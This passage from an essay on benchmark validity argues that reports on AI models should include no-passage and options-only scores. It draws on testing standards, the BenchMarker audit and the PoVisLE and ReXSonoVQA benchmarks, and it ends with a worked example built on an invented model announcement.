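#### Changes in ranking

Filtering changed the rankings on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first. Neither swap means much by itself, because the margins were small. After filtering, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about five questions ahead of GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro and about ten behind on MedXpertQA-MM, where it had been about eight ahead. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more interesting. Much of that lead came from questions that at least one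 of the three models could answer, or guess, without the image.

### Filters go out of date

MMMU-Pro used the most cautious of the three filters. Yue and colleagues gave every question, without its images, to four openly available models, including Llama 3 70B, ten times each. They required an answer even when a model responded that it needed to see an image. They sampled 1,800 of the questions that passed the filter, then had experts and language models increase the number of options from four to ten. The experts removed 70 of these questions during this step.

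Without the images, GPT-5.1 later got 48% of the remaining items right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50% and Gemini 3 Pro 45%. Asadi and colleagues say they used the four-option version, for which Yue and colleagues give a chance level of 24.9%. After a correction for guessing, the three models could answer between 26% and 33% of the filtered set.

The filter's rule explains part of this, since an item could stay even if two of the four models always got it right. The four models were also much weaker than GPT-5.1, and the questions had been public for more than a year when GPT-5.1 was tested. With ten options, prompted models would probably do worse without the images, although Chandak and colleagues' small trained model did well from the options alone.

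MicroVQA's rewritten items also became less effective as models improved. The rewriting loop stopped when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to answer without the images, but within about a year Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer 45% of the items correctly that way. A filter or rewrite therefore works only for models about as strong as the ones used to make it. Benchmark makers should keep the deleted items and repeat the no-passage test with each new generation of models.

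### When to delete, rewrite or keep a question

Deletion suits large benchmarks whose questions took little effort to write. Ming and colleagues could accept losing three quarters of their items because a language model had written them. Deletion is also the right choice for an item like the one about birds flying south if nobody can change the passage.

The evaluator should check which kinds of questions are being removed. Brown and colleagues' rules removed 86% of VSI-Bench's medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the shorter benchmark tests a different mix of skills. Removing questions can also change which answers are most common, so the evaluator should then repeat the test for learnable patterns.

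Rewriting questions makes more sense than deleting them when they are scarce or slow to write. Each MicroVQA question took a biologist 30 to 40 minutes, and deleting three quarters of them would waste about 400 hours of work. If a model scores well when it sees only the answer options, the distractors are probably at fault. If it doesn't, the writer should look for a name or description in the question that gives too much away, or make a second version of the passage.

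Some flagged items are worth keeping and scoring separately. Deleting items from a benchmark that researchers have used for years makes new scores impossible to compare with old ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released their shortened VSI-Bench beside the original, much as Gururangan and colleagues had done with SNLI's hard items. Separate scoring also suits items that test knowledge the benchmark is supposed to cover, and items that only one model can answer without the passage, since these still work for other models.

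## What a benchmark should report

Filtering or rewriting questions stops working as models improve, so a benchmark score is hard to interpret without the same model's score when the passages are removed. Developers usually publish only the score with the passages. People who write tests for humans have had rules about this kind of omission for decades.

### What the testing standards require

The main reference for test publishers in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have published together since 1966. The 2014 edition begins with validity, and its overarching rule is that a developer should state clearly how people are meant to interpret the scores for each use and provide evidence for each interpretation.

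The standards describe two ways a test can go wrong. It can miss part of the skill, as a reading test does if its passages are too similar, or something outside the skill can affect the scores, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. One example the standards give for reading tests is "familiarity with the subject matter of the reading passages". Language models have this familiarity with almost every subject people write about in public.

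Under another rule, if the case for a score depends on assumptions about how test takers reach their answers, the developer should support those assumptions with theory or evidence. A claim that a model understands documents depends on the assumption that it got its answers from the documents.

AERA, APA and NCME suggest breaking an interpretation into smaller claims and checking each one. For "this model understands contracts", the claims might be:

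- Models can't reliably answer the questions without the contracts.
- The model's answers change when the relevant terms of a contract change.
- The contracts and questions resemble those that customers will bring.
- The marking accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

Strong evidence for one claim doesn't reduce the need for evidence for the others. A benchmark maker who hires lawyers to write the questions and check the answers has good evidence for the last two claims but none for the first.

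The validity chapter doesn't require a no-passage test or treat any type of evidence as inherently better than another. A developer could, for example, support the first claim by inventing every contract. But developers should warn users about any likely interpretation that nobody has checked. If they haven't tested the model without the contracts, they can still report its accuracy on the questions, as long as they caution readers against treating that accuracy as a measure of reading.

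### What an automatic audit can and can't find

Many benchmark makers fall well short of this. Balepur and colleagues, who built the BenchMarker toolkit, surveyed 39 papers from 2013 to 2025 that introduced multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control. Several of those papers had taken their questions from human exams and assumed the questions were sound.

BenchMarker uses language models to make three checks:

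- **Contamination.** It searches Google for the question and its answer, and GPT-5 judges whether any page reproduces the item.
- **Shortcuts.** Three models answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. BenchMarker flags the item if they find the right answer but their guess doesn't match the real question.
- **Writing errors.** Models apply 19 rules, one at a time, from a rubric that Tarrant and colleagues used on nursing exams in 2006. The rules require, for example, exactly one best answer, plausible distractors and options of similar length.

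The shortcut check reduced the share of suspect items on TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%, because the models had usually worked out the question. But they guessed the question after answering, so a matching guess doesn't prove that they used it to find the answer. A model could pick the odd one out and then think of a question to fit it.

Balepur and colleagues tested the judges against 8,042 human labels. On items from AI benchmarks, the best judges agreed with people 71% of the time on contamination and 82% on both shortcuts and writing errors. Two people agreed with each other at least about 84% of the time. A judge that never found a writing error would have agreed with people 74% of the time, only 8 points less than the best judge. The contamination check missed more than 40% of the items that people found online, so its counts are probably too low.

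Balepur and colleagues audited up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. In seven, more than 90% of the items seemed to break at least two of 19 writing rules. HellaSwag's items broke about eight on average. Items from student exams had fewer writing errors but could be found online more often, many of them on study sites.

Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest. Removing the items with errors changed some models' ranks by up to two places, while removing contaminated items or those with shortcuts changed none. Balepur and colleagues therefore think writing errors are the most important flaw to fix.

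That may be right for the audited benchmarks, but a reading test could pass all three checks without measuring reading. BenchMarker never withholds a passage, so it wouldn't flag the item about birds flying south if a model picked "To find food" and also guessed the question.

The audit also showed that repairs can add faults. By BenchMarker's count, the extra distractors that a language model wrote for MMLU-Pro raised the share of items with implausible distractors from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the answer is "zero", but the added distractor "does not change" is also correct. When Balepur and colleagues asked three models to correct writing errors in TruthfulQA, more than half of the rewritten items had a new one. A benchmark maker should therefore rerun every check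 after a repair, including the no-passage test.

Bean and colleagues advise testing background knowledge separately, which comes closer to asking for a no-passage score. But unlike a no-passage test, a separate knowledge test wouldn't reveal cues in the wording of the questions.

### A minimum report

The following list is a proposal based on the evidence from human and machine testing. No professional body has adopted it.

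| Line | What to give |
|---|---|
| Full score | Accuracy with everything shown |
| No-passage score | The same model and items, with the passages withheld |
| Options-only score | The same model and items, with the passages and questions withheld |
| Chance level | The score for blind guessing, for each type of question |
| Size | The number of items and passages, and the margin of error for each score |
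| Score on passage-dependent items | Accuracy on the items that the model can't answer without the passage, and how the evaluator identified or estimated them |
| Prompt | The exact wording for each run, and the number of refusals |
| Date | When the test took place, and the exact version of the model |

Two benchmarks from 2026 already report most of this. PoVisLE, the Polish benchmark in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, has 1,960 test questions about images. *ReXSonoVQA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 514 questions about ultrasound clips.

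The first three scores have to come from the same model because models differ so much in what they can answer without the passages. *SuperMemory-VQA* (Alam, Siam and colleagues, 2026) has 4,853 questions about recordings from camera glasses. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 61.0%. To check that the questions needed the recordings, the researchers gave 1,017 of them to a small text model, Qwen3-8B. It scored 23.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so they concluded that the questions gave away very little. But Qwen3-8B's score can't show how many of Gemini's right answers needed the recordings.

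PoVisLE reports the test for several of the models it ranks, including the best one, Qwen3.5-397B. With its reasoning mode on, that model scored 71.5% with the images and 31.8% without them.

These overall scores also show why a benchmark should report the chance level for each type of question. Guessing would get 16.8% overall on PoVisLE, but 50% on yes/no questions, almost nothing on open-ended ones and 0.4% on multiple-choice ones, where a model must pick the right option in every rotation of the order. Without the images, Qwen got 54% of the yes/no questions right, little better than guessing. It got 29% of the multiple-choice questions right, far above chance, so those most need repair.

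An options-only score would help with that repair. PoVisLE instead removed the question and kept the image, and Qwen still got 56% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 66% when it had everything. The image often pointed to the right option without the question, but this result can't show whether the options alone would have given away the answer.

The number of passages matters because questions about the same passage give an evaluator less information than questions about different passages. PoVisLE accounts for this in its 95% margins of error by resampling whole images, along with all their questions.

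The score on passage-dependent items is closest to what most readers want to know, and it is the only one that PoVisLE's readers have to calculate themselves. If Qwen could still answer the 29% of multiple-choice questions it had answered without images once it had them, it got about 52% of the others right, which is 14 points lower than the published 66%.

A benchmark should report the prompt and the number of refusals because they help explain low scores. Without the images, Claude Sonnet 5 got only 4% of PoVisLE's multiple-choice questions right. It may have had less knowledge than Qwen, refused more often or changed its guess when the options changed order. A count of refusals would at least show whether refusals are a likely explanation.

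The date tells a reader how far to trust an old no-passage score, since newer models may know more of the answers.

Wang and colleagues tested four models with and without the ultrasound clips. On questions about correcting a poor image, the clips added very little to the models' scores. Readers could not have seen this from the full scores alone. The paper's comparison with seven other medical benchmarks lists no score without images for any of them, though one has only text questions and so has no images to withhold. The seven include ReXVQA, the set of chest X-ray questions on which a small text-only model later beat radiologists.

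### Judging a score without these lines

Suppose a company publishes this invented announcement:

> Calder 4 scores 84% on LeaseBench, up from 76% for Calder 3. It understands commercial leases better than any model we have released.

A reader can start with the paper that introduced LeaseBench. Suppose the benchmark has 500 four-option questions about leases that companies have published in official filings. Guessing would get 25%. A rise of eight points is unlikely to be luck with 500 questions, though it could easily be with 100. Because the leases are public, both models may have seen them in training, and Calder 4 may have seen more of them.

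The announcement doesn't give either model's score without the leases. Here are two possibilities, both consistent with the published figures:

| | Calder 3 | Calder 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 76% | 84% |
| **If the scores without the leases are** | 28% | 28% |
| Accuracy on questions that need the lease | 75% | 83% |
| **If the scores without the leases are** | 50% | 68% |
| Accuracy on questions that need the lease | 64% | 62.5% |

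(The accuracy figures assume random guessing on questions that the model can't answer.)

In the first case, Calder 4 reads leases better than Calder 3. In the second, it reads them no better, and the whole improvement comes from questions it can answer without the lease. The announcement supports only the claim that Calder 4 gets more LeaseBench questions right than Calder 3.

If the questions are public, the reader can give 100 of them to Calder 4 without the leases. The margin of error would be nine or ten percentage points, which is small enough to tell 28% from 68%. A law firm considering buying the model would learn more by testing it on the firm's own unpublished leases, with questions about terms that vary between leases.

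### Cost, leaks and new models

The two extra runs add little to the cost of testing a model on long documents. Half of the questions in LongBench v2 come with at least 54,000 words of material. If one of those questions and its options take up 150 words, a run without the document sends the model less than 0.3% as much text. The model's own reasoning still costs money, and with short passages the two extra runs could more than double the bill. In that case, doing the extra runs on a random sample of 300 items would be enough to show a serious problem.

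BenchMarker costs more per item because the writing check alone needs 19 separate judgements. Balepur and colleagues suggest using Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does almost as well for about a quarter of the price.

A more serious worry is that reporting all this will leak the test. The no-passage run adds almost no risk, since the company that hosts the model has already received the same questions in the full run. Publishing the exact prompt doesn't require publishing the test questions, because the wording around each question is usually the same.

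Outsiders need some items to check the results. PoVisLE released 406 questions and kept its 1,960 test questions private. This is a good arrangement, but the public questions were chosen to illustrate the range of question types, not as a random sample of the test, so a model's score on them without the images may be a poor guide to its score on the hidden ones.

Finally, someone has to repeat the test for every new model. This is a burden, but test publishers face it too. AERA, APA and NCME note that the law may require an updated validation study when the people taking a test change. Moving to a model with far more knowledge than its predecessors is at least as big a change as moving to a new group of test takers.

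Whoever publishes the new full score should do this work, because they already have the model and the questions. Benchmark makers can make it easier by supplying a script that runs all three conditions together. BenchMarker already does this for its own checks, using Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. It is designed to let other researchers add measures, and a no-passage score would be a sensible addition.
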